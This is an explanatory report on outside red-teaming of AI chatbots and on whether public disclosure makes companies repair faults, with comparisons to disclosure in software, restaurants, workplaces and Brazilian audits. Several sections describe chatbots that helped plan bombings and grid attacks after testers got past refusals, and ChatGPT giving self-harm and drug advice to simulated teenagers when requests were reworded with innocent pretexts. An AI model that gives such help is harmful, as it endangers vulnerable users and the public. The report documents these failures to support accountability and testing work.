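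In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute tries to compare how companies handle such testing. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and choosing their own weights. Half the indicators for risk assessment concern outside scrutiny: independent review of the company's safety tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report faults.

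Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four companies an F. The institute ranked OpenAI first in this area, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. But it found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Working with many testers doesn't ensure that anyone outside the company judges whether it keeps its promises.

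The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its indicators reflect that goal. Companies can earn credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's survey. One of the seven reviewers was a founding research director at AISI, which tests some of the companies being graded. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

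These features matter more for the grades, which depend on judgement, than for the factual evidence. The index is useful for comparing how much outside testing companies allow, but nobody can tell from a C+ whether a company has fixed a particular fault. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the release of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether private reports were enough

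Companies have repaired faults before the public knew about them. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day in the summer of 2025 but did not describe them publicly until September. It also worked on AISI's and the private testers' findings on GPT-5.6 before publishing the system card. Publicity cannot have triggered these repairs, although OpenAI may have expected to publish the results and wanted them to look good.

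OpenAI also faced other pressures. The testers worked for governments or had been invited by the company, the faults could have helped hackers or people seeking biological weapons, and OpenAI was often preparing to release a model. A private report from a parents' group about a chatbot's cold replies would put much less pressure on the company.

The companies also chose which cases to describe. Suppose a company receives 30 reports, repairs ten within a week, takes six months over another ten and never repairs the rest. If it publishes only the first ten, readers will see every fault repaired within a week. None of the accounts above describes a safeguard fault that the company refused to repair, whereas the European audit reports contain several refusals. Perhaps AI companies accept every finding from invited testers, but they may be publicising only the ones they accept.

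On this evidence, private reporting can be enough when a company wants to fix a fault and can do so quickly. Publication is more likely to matter when the company is reluctant or the repair is slow, and companies are least likely to describe those cases in their own accounts. A public log of every finding, with the date the tester reported it and the result of the tester's own retest, would show how common such cases are.

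## What uninvited tests found and whether companies responded

In an uninvited test, outsiders use ordinary accounts or paid API access, without the company's help or consent, and decide for themselves what to publish. These tests have covered everyday harms that cooperative tests mostly leave out, such as a chatbot's failure to protect a teenager who mentions self-harm.

### Help with planning violence

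The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the most used generative AI platforms at the time. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and tested two chatbots on each.

All four chatbots produced plans that GAO considered feasible after its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Each plan took less than 12 hours. Every chatbot at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO found that the chatbots could assemble existing information within hours instead of weeks or months.

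Success with all four proves that a determined person could defeat each product's safeguards, but it does not measure how often they fail. GAO notes that the time needed to defeat them could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, and CNN tested ten chatbots for CCDH's report *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026. The researchers posed as users who hinted at violent intentions, in scenarios based on real kinds of attack in the US and the EU. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, including Perplexity in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

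Claude's results in the two tests are compatible. GAO set out to defeat refusals, and a chatbot that usually refuses requests for help may still comply when someone keeps trying. CCDH's test is more useful for comparing products because it tested all ten on the same kinds of scenario. At least one did much better than most, which is evidence that safer behaviour was technically possible at the time. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included how often each chatbot refused harmless requests.

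### GAO's decision to report results under letters

GAO named the four chatbots it tested but reported their individual results as Platforms A to D. It assigned both the letters and the scenarios at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). All four failed, so the main finding applies to every company, and the letters hide only which chatbot produced which plan.

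There are good reasons to identify the chatbots only by letter. Attackers could use the names to choose a product, and one test of each chatbot, on two different scenarios, would be a poor basis for ranking them. But the letters also reduce the pressure on companies to make repairs, because each company can treat the result as an industry-wide problem and customers don't know which company to ask about a particular failure.

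GAO completed the report on 16 October 2026 and released it to the public on 18 November, 33 days later. The delay may have been unrelated to repairs, because GAO commonly lets the members of Congress who requested a report hold it back for up to 30 days. The companies had more than a month to make repairs, since GAO tested the chatbots in the spring and interviewed company officials before it finished the report. Those officials generally said that their companies would continue to improve the safety of their platforms, without specifying a fault, a repair or a date. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models, so readers could not tell whether the same methods still worked.

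### Simulated teenagers in 2025

For CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers prepared 20 prompts for each and recorded conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, they tested whether a short, innocent-sounding reason would change its answer. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, and its first harmful advice about self-harm came within two minutes.

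CCDH then sent each prompt to the underlying model, GPT-4o, 20 times through the API. Researchers read all 1,200 responses and labelled 638 (53%) as harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The 53% figure is less precise than 1,200 responses would suggest. All 638 harmful responses came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which produced harmful responses about 89% of the time. If each prompt counts as one observation, the sample shrinks from 1,200 to 60 and the 95% range widens from 50–56% to about 41–65%. The requests also went through the API instead of a teenager's account, so the figure describes the model more than the protections a 13-year-old would have had. There were few such protections at the time, because OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls.

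OpenAI replied that conversations can start harmlessly and move to more sensitive topics, and that its work was continuing. FOX 2 Detroit's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* noted that the company did not say how quickly it would fix the faults.

In September 2025, CCDH tried reporting faults privately. Its researchers used an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to collect harmful answers from GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o. They sent the 20 worst to OpenAI through its reporting form for EU users. CCDH reported in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that after two weeks it had received one reply, in which OpenAI did not identify the report it was answering or promise any change. By contrast, when US government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

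The comparison is not entirely fair, because those were security flaws and the government testers were in direct contact with OpenAI's engineers. A missing reply also does not prove that OpenAI repaired nothing, and the company updated its default model two days after CCDH stopped checking for replies. But an ordinary user who reported a dangerous answer would probably have received no reply either, and would not have known whether anyone had read the report.

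### Did ChatGPT improve between 2025 and 2026?

CCDH has published three sets of figures on ChatGPT. The second comes from a report that Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, calls *The Illusion of AI Safety*. CCDH sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and published the results in October 2025. The third comes from *Safety Not Found*, published in November 2026, which tested the protections OpenAI had added since.

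| CCDH report | What it tested | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend*, August 2025 | GPT-4o through the API; 60 prompts, 20 times each | 638 of 1,200 (53%) |
| *Fake Friend*, August 2025 | ChatGPT with teenage accounts; requests reworded after refusals | 45 of 60 prompts (75%) |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety*, October 2025 | GPT-4o; 120 prompts | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety*, October 2025 | GPT-5; the same 120 prompts | 63 of 120 (53%) |
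| *Safety Not Found*, November 2026 | ChatGPT with simulated child users | 41% |
| *Safety Not Found*, November 2026 | The same, with simple bypass techniques | 82% |

Readers could draw opposite conclusions from the table. Comparing the first figure with the 41% suggests that ChatGPT had become safer, but the two tests in which researchers worked around refusals show a rise from 75% to 82%.

Neither comparison is sound. GPT-4o scored 53% on one set of CCDH's prompts and 43% on another, so changing the prompts may be enough to move the result by ten points, nearly as much as the fall from 53% to 41%. The tests also accessed the product in different ways. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) omits the number of responses behind the 2026 percentages and the version of ChatGPT, which makes the later figures even harder to compare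 with the earlier ones.

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is better designed because both models received the same prompts, but the gap is only 11 responses. If the two sets of answers were separate random samples, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 16% of the time. CCDH could strengthen the comparison by reporting how many prompts got worse answers from GPT-5 and how many got better ones.

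OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, without the extra protections in the ChatGPT app, and before the early October update. Landymore quotes the reply in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. The objection limits how far the result applies to the app, but the test still gives no sign that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o on these prompts.

Measuring the change properly would take little work. CCDH published all 60 of its 2025 prompts, so anyone could send them again from a current teen account and apply the same definition of harm. The retest would also need some unpublished prompts.

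### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already spent five weeks testing ChatGPT with teen accounts, so it could run the same prompts again after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. This comparison makes the test reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* the best-designed of the uninvited tests of ChatGPT described here.

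The mental health part of the test used 390 prompts. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. The institute's testers then recorded what each reply contained.

| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
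| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, a finding the institute's summary emphasises, but it had missed almost as many before, and the difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance. It was especially steep for depression, from 63% to 3%, although hotline referrals for drugs and alcohol rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share offering some kind of resource stayed at 88%.

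ChatGPT generally refused the most dangerous requests, such as those for methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and the clinicians judged much of what it wrote to be sound. But it gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of them called for one.

The institute acknowledges that the two rounds happened at different times, so a change in the underlying model, rather than the new teen settings, could have caused the differences. It also did not measure how often its graders agreed. The results are therefore better evidence of how the product changed between July and September than of why it changed.

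OpenAI disputed the conclusion about crisis referrals, saying its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because ChatGPT could show more hotlines in total, including to teenagers who do not need them, while showing one less often when a teenager is in danger. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the share of conversations about suicide in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline.

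### The disputed test of parental alerts

The institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent account to find out what triggers a parental alert. Testers then talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The institute checked its records and found that it had linked some accounts less than three hours before the test and others earlier. It kept its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

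The strength of the evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If alerts work half the time in conversations like these, the chance that 12 properly linked accounts would all fail to trigger one is about 1 in 4,000. If only four had been linked for long enough, the chance is 1 in 16, which is much weaker evidence. The institute could resolve most of the dispute by publishing the linking time for each account, or by repeating the test a day after linking.

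In the institute's longer tests before the launch, an account that sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource, triggered two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other after three days. After the launch, a different account sent 450 prompts and also triggered two alerts, both within an hour of the testing on those topics. The alerts seem to have become faster but remained rare. The institute suspects that they depend on how much a teenager has said over time and not on how serious any one message is, but four alerts are too few to establish that.

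Other outsiders have found problems with the timing of the controls. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* lists delayed enforcement among the gaps it found with a simulated teen account. According to Newsroom America, CCDH reported in *Safety Not Found* that ChatGPT failed to alert parents in almost all cases.

OpenAI has since added the linking delay to a help article. This repair is small but useful, because a parent who links the accounts when a child seems to be in trouble that evening can now learn that the alerts will not work immediately.

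The test of age prediction raises a similar problem of timing. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI responded that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The test ended too early to show that the system fails, but it showed that a 13-year-old who registers as an adult may spend at least a week without the full teen protections.

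Sometimes the tester and the company agreed on what happened but disagreed about whether it was a fault. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode, but teenagers can leave that mode by deleting a word from their message. The institute considered this a failed parental control, while OpenAI said it had designed Study Hours to be flexible. If the criteria had been agreed in advance, the auditor would have had to settle whether this counted as a fault before testing began.

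### An assessor that had campaigned with the company

On 9 January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI would jointly support the California ballot measure that they later dropped, and its founder welcomed OpenAI's "full support". Nine months later, Common Sense Media's institute gave ChatGPT the worst of its five ratings and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product.

The alliance evidently did not win OpenAI a favourable rating. It could even have encouraged a harsh one, if the institute wanted to prove its independence from the company. Common Sense Media has also argued for compulsory audits for a year, and evidence of weak safeguards supports that argument. Nothing in the assessment shows that either motive changed a result.

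Funding is also a concern. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it tests, but does not name them. It says the institute keeps complete editorial independence. Readers should know whether OpenAI is one of these funders and whether its competitors are, since a competitor might benefit from a bad rating for ChatGPT.

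The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave it no say over the findings or the rating. It then reported OpenAI's point about linking times, even though this weakened the institute's most striking result. This is better practice than in several of the cooperative tests, where the company could approve what the testers published.

### How well the usual objections hold up

Companies and critics often complain that testers write unrealistic prompts, and some of CCDH's deserve the complaint because they are too innocent. Its 2025 list includes "What are the best foods for overcoming stress instantly?", a harmless question from almost anyone. With such prompts included, the 53% share of harmful responses probably understates the failure rate for dangerous requests. Other prompts used the vocabulary of online self-harm communities, which some vulnerable teenagers would know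 but most would not.

The Youth AI Safety Institute says in its *Risk Assessments* that its prompts imitate the topics and questions young people raise. Psychiatrists also decided in advance which prompts needed a crisis resource, which made it harder to choose the standard after seeing the answers. Even so, neither organisation can say how often real teenagers write such prompts. Realism matters less for GAO's test because the safeguard is supposed to stop people who are trying to defeat it.

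Whether a small sample is enough depends on the claim. One harmful answer to a 13-year-old proves that a fault exists, and GAO needed only one feasible plan from each chatbot, but neither result is enough to estimate how often chatbots give such answers. Large totals can also mislead, as the 1,200 responses in *Fake Friend* did.

Advocacy groups have reasons to look for bad results. CCDH raises money from people worried about online harm, and according to Newsroom America, its research is helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A group in that position might choose prompts likely to produce failures or stop testing once it has a striking example. Readers can check for this when the group publishes its prompts and definitions, as CCDH did in 2025. The 2026 percentages warrant more caution until the same details are as easy to check. CCDH also reported Claude's good results in *Killer Apps*,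 which counts in its favour, although the comparison made the other chatbots look worse.

Companies most often reply that the testers used an outdated version. That is relevant to someone deciding whether to use the product today, but it is a poor answer to the finding if people were using that version at the time of the test. Companies that reply this way also assume that newer versions are safer, which CCDH's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 gives some reason to doubt. If the prompts are published, a company could run them on its new version within a day and release the results.

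The related complaint, that testers used the API instead of the app, is stronger, but the app was not clearly safer in *Fake Friend*. CCDH got a harmful answer to 75% of its prompts in the app, while 60% of them produced at least one harmful answer in 20 tries through the API. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the app's testers could reword their requests. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They developed their prompts through the API, then had people use them in the consumer app with a child's account while monitoring the linked parent's inbox. This takes more work, and testers who do it on ordinary accounts may risk suspension.

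### What the companies changed

| Test | Company's reply | Change announced | Repeat of the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend*, August 2025 | OpenAI: work continuing | Parental controls in September and a model update in October 2025, not tied to the report | None reported |
| CCDH's 20 private reports, September 2025 | One reply from OpenAI | None tied to the reports | None reported |
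| *The Illusion of AI Safety*, October 2025 | OpenAI: outdated version, tested through the API | OpenAI cites its October update | None reported |
| *Killer Apps*, March 2026 | Meta: a fix; Google and OpenAI: newer models | Nothing specific | None reported |
| ChatGPT for Teens, October 2026 | OpenAI disputes the methods and findings | Help article now gives the linking delay | None reported |
| GAO, released November 2026 | All four: will keep improving safety | Nothing specific | None reported |

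Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports the companies' replies to *Killer Apps*. Meta said it had taken steps to fix "the issue identified" but did not describe the fix. A newer model from Google or OpenAI might be safer, but neither company's reply gave new results on CCDH's scenarios.

The most substantial changes came in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company introduced parental controls that September. *Fake Friend* had criticised their absence a month earlier. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says more than 170 mental health experts helped with this work.

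Some outside evidence suggests that these efforts, or similar ones at other companies, had an effect. Common Sense Media (2025) found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had recently become better at handling explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. The improvement came in the area that had received the most public attention, as one would expect if publicity affected what companies repaired first.

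But CCDH's report was only one source of pressure. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI the same summer, and California was considering new rules for chatbots. OpenAI also says it was already working on its responses to distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. Nobody can tell from this sequence what OpenAI would have done without the report. Of the changes in the table, only the new wording in the help article clearly resulted from a particular test.

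Common Sense Media's worsening ratings of ChatGPT do not establish that the product became riskier for teenagers. It was rated a moderate risk for them in the summer of 2025, a high risk that October and an unacceptable one in 2026. The institute warns that it has expanded its methods and that its last two assessments do not directly measure how ChatGPT changed.

### A comparison of named and unnamed companies

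To learn whether publicity causes repairs, researchers need to compare companies that received publicity with companies that did not. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini came closest to doing this in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which concerns face analysis, an older technology than chatbots.

It followed *Gender Shades*, an audit by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers named the companies when they published the results in February 2018.

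That August, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' current products and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not examined.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Error rate for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
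| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, were still making about as many mistakes with this group as the named companies had made before that audit. General improvement in face analysis should have helped Amazon and Kairos too, so the pattern supports the idea that naming companies leads them to repair faults.

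The main weakness is that nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so either company might have improved a great deal from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random, so Microsoft and Face++ may have been quicker to adopt better methods for reasons unrelated to the audit. With only five companies, one unusual case makes a large difference. IBM, which the first audit named, ended up closer to Kairos than to Microsoft.

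Even if the audit caused the improvements, publication may not have been necessary. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, so a private warning might have been enough for some. The companies also knew which task and groups of people the auditors cared about, so they could have concentrated on those and left other faults alone. Even a narrow repair would have helped darker-skinned women who used the products.

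The result may not carry over to chatbots. The researchers had an answer they treated as correct for each photograph, and they could measure a repair by testing the same photographs again. There is often no agreed correct way for a chatbot to reply to a teenager in distress. The evidence is also eight years old and comes from companies that faced little regulation of these products.

Researchers could improve on the comparison by testing ten chatbots, reporting the faults privately to all ten companies, publishing the results for five chosen at random, and repeating the tests after six months. This would separate the effect of publication from that of a private report, though ten companies would still be a small sample. The researchers would also be withholding known dangers from the parents of teenagers who use the other five, so they would need to limit the delay and exclude the most serious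 faults from it.

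## What disclosure has done in other industries

Regulators in other industries have published inspection results for decades, and some of their rules come close to an experiment. In Brazil, a lottery decided which local governments would be audited. In the United States, a workplace fined slightly more than a fixed amount often became the subject of a press release, while one fined slightly less usually did not. Studies of such rules give stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything so far on AI, where nobody has yet compared publicised and unpublicised chatbot companies in this way. Other studies found that a published measure can improve without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure.

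### Faster patches for software

Software is the industry most like AI. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that publicly disclosing a security flaw multiplied the chance of the company releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if companies had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be patched in about 69 days, and raising that chance to 2.5% would shorten the time to about 27 days.

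The main difficulty in measuring the effect of disclosure is that people do not choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the researchers' figures for 2001 to 2003 without statistical adjustment and showed that publicly disclosed flaws lasted longer than private ones. One likely reason is that people who find the most dangerous flaws tend to report them privately, and companies patch those first. Arora and colleagues took severity into account, which makes their estimate more believable than the raw comparison. However, the estimated size of the effect still depends on whether their model captured all the important differences between public and private flaws.

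Fixed deadlines have a good record. Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and companies had fixed 351 of them, or 93%, by early 2022. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Companies can evidently work to such a deadline, but some would have fixed the flaws as quickly without one, and there is no comparison group to show how much difference the deadline made.

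### The dispute over restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade card in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Restaurants improved almost as much in cities where displaying the card was still voluntary, perhaps because owners expected it to become mandatory soon.

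Higher scores could simply mean that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. They estimated that the cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 other places, from Seattle to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades, and people cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified.

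In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho and colleagues argue that the 20% figure is wrong. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, where admissions for foodborne illness rose by 3.2% in 1998 while those in Los Angeles fell by 13.3%. The comparison works only if both places would have followed the same trend without the cards. But Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which investigators traced mainly to a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants:

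| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced the cards in 1998. It produced an "effect" about as large as the one for Los Angeles, although none of the counties had changed its policy.

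Ho and colleagues also found a fault in Jin and Leslie's statistical model. It used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, and assumed that outside Los Angeles these illnesses followed the same trend as foodborne ones, which they did not. When Ho and colleagues corrected the model and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the effect disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with northern and central California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of the south was not significant. They suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that window cards in one county would then need to have had an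 immediate and equal effect across ten counties covering 55,000 square miles. The outbreak is a much better explanation, because the decline began in 1994, more than three years before the cards.

The cards may still have affected health. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so admissions vary sharply from year to year, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warn in an early version of their reanalysis that sounder methods could miss even a substantial benefit. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports a more favourable study from another city. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. The evidence that grades affect scores and customers' choices is therefore still reasonably good, but the most famous evidence that they prevent illness has not held up.

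Where customers see a grade also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and warned restaurants were less likely to get a second warning. The city had already collected the scores, so the gain came from showing them to people who were deciding where to eat.

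### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2009, it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not make the cutoff public. A workplace fined $41,000 is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, so comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff comes close to a randomized test of publicity.

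In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this comparison to study whether publicity about one employer led others nearby to improve so they could avoid the same publicity. *Actionable Auditing* had examined only whether the companies it named improved more than those it did not.

Johnson's draft (2017) reports that when a workplace's fine was just above the cutoff for a press release, later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations on average, a fall of 19% from the usual 2.36. But officials did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Johnson therefore divided 0.45 by 0.26 to estimate the effect of an actual press release, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73%.

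Nearby employers in other sectors did not change. Johnson repeated the test with false cutoffs, where OSHA had no reason to issue a press release, and found no effect. Both results are evidence that publicity caused the improvement. Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, objected that too many other things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. Those other things should be about the same on either side of the real cutoff, which answers much of his objection.

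The size of the effect is less certain, because dividing by 0.26 makes any error in the original estimate almost four times as large. The result for serious accidents seems especially unreliable. Johnson found 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations when a nearby fine was above the cutoff. If press releases caused the whole difference, the same division would give a fall of well over 100%, which is impossible, so chance probably exaggerated the estimate.

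The study's best-known claim is that one press release has the same effect as 210 inspections. Johnson explained the reasoning to Safety+Health magazine for its article *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles, and violations fell by about 30%. A normal inspection cuts later violations at the same site by 48%. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30 / 0.48, or about 194 inspections, close to the published number. The result depends heavily on how far the effect spreads. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and put the figure at 40 or more.

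Ordinary inspections seem to have much weaker effects on other workplaces. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* found that when OSHA inspected a randomly chosen workplace, injuries at the same company's other sites fell by 2.2% over the next four years. That study measured injuries instead of violations, so its result does not conflict with Johnson's, but Johnson's effect is unusually large.

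The improvement depended on who could use the information. Johnson found that employers improved after a press release in places where labour unions were strong, even if their own workers did not belong to one, but found no improvement where unions were weak. Business customers can also react. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release about it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

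Foulke also objected that an employer with 100 lesser violations and a $5,000 penalty would not have appeared in a press release, however badly it ran its workplace. The same objection applies to any system that publishes only the worst results. According to Johnson, the Trump administration later discontinued the press release policy.

### Audits by lottery in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors visited each one for a week or two to check accounts, inspect building work and confirm that public services existed. The government published the reports online and sent them to the bodies that investigate and prosecute corruption. By early 2015, it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

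Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with those that had been audited before. A lottery had chosen both groups, so the earlier audit should be the only systematic difference between them. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities.

Fear of punishment seems to have mattered more than fear of voters. Ferraz and Finan had earlier found that voters used audit reports published before an election to reward honest mayors and punish corrupt ones. But Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate the possible causes, and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to legal and other consequences outside elections. Past audits also made legal action against a municipality's politicians 20% more likely. The 72% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors judge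 risk, so it is less certain than the 8% fall, which comes almost directly from the lottery.

The lottery also cannot show how much of the effect came from publication rather than the audit itself, since the government published every report. Where local media could spread the news, however, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. Mayors seem to have learned from this coverage that they faced a real risk of being audited. Yet the model predicts only a modest benefit from giving every municipality such news, because some mayors would learn that audits were less common than they had feared.

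Surprise may also matter. Avis and colleagues contrast their results with a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption only briefly. Politicians there could predict the audits, unlike the mayors in Brazil.

The Brazilian audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. A mayor can decide to stop stealing, but the staff of a badly run office may not know how to do better. Many faults in AI safeguards are more like mismanagement. A company can quickly decide to stop hiding its alert records, but its engineers will not learn from pressure alone how to make a chatbot detect warning signs scattered across a month of conversations.

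### Publication as the penalty for not repairing

In Los Angeles and Brazil, the authorities published results whether or not anyone had repaired the faults. In US accounting, publication depends partly on repair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, every year for those with at least 100 such clients and at least once every three years for the rest. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits immediately. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls, meaning how the firm trains, supervises and checks its auditors, go into a second part of the report, which stays private unless the firm fails to fix the problems.

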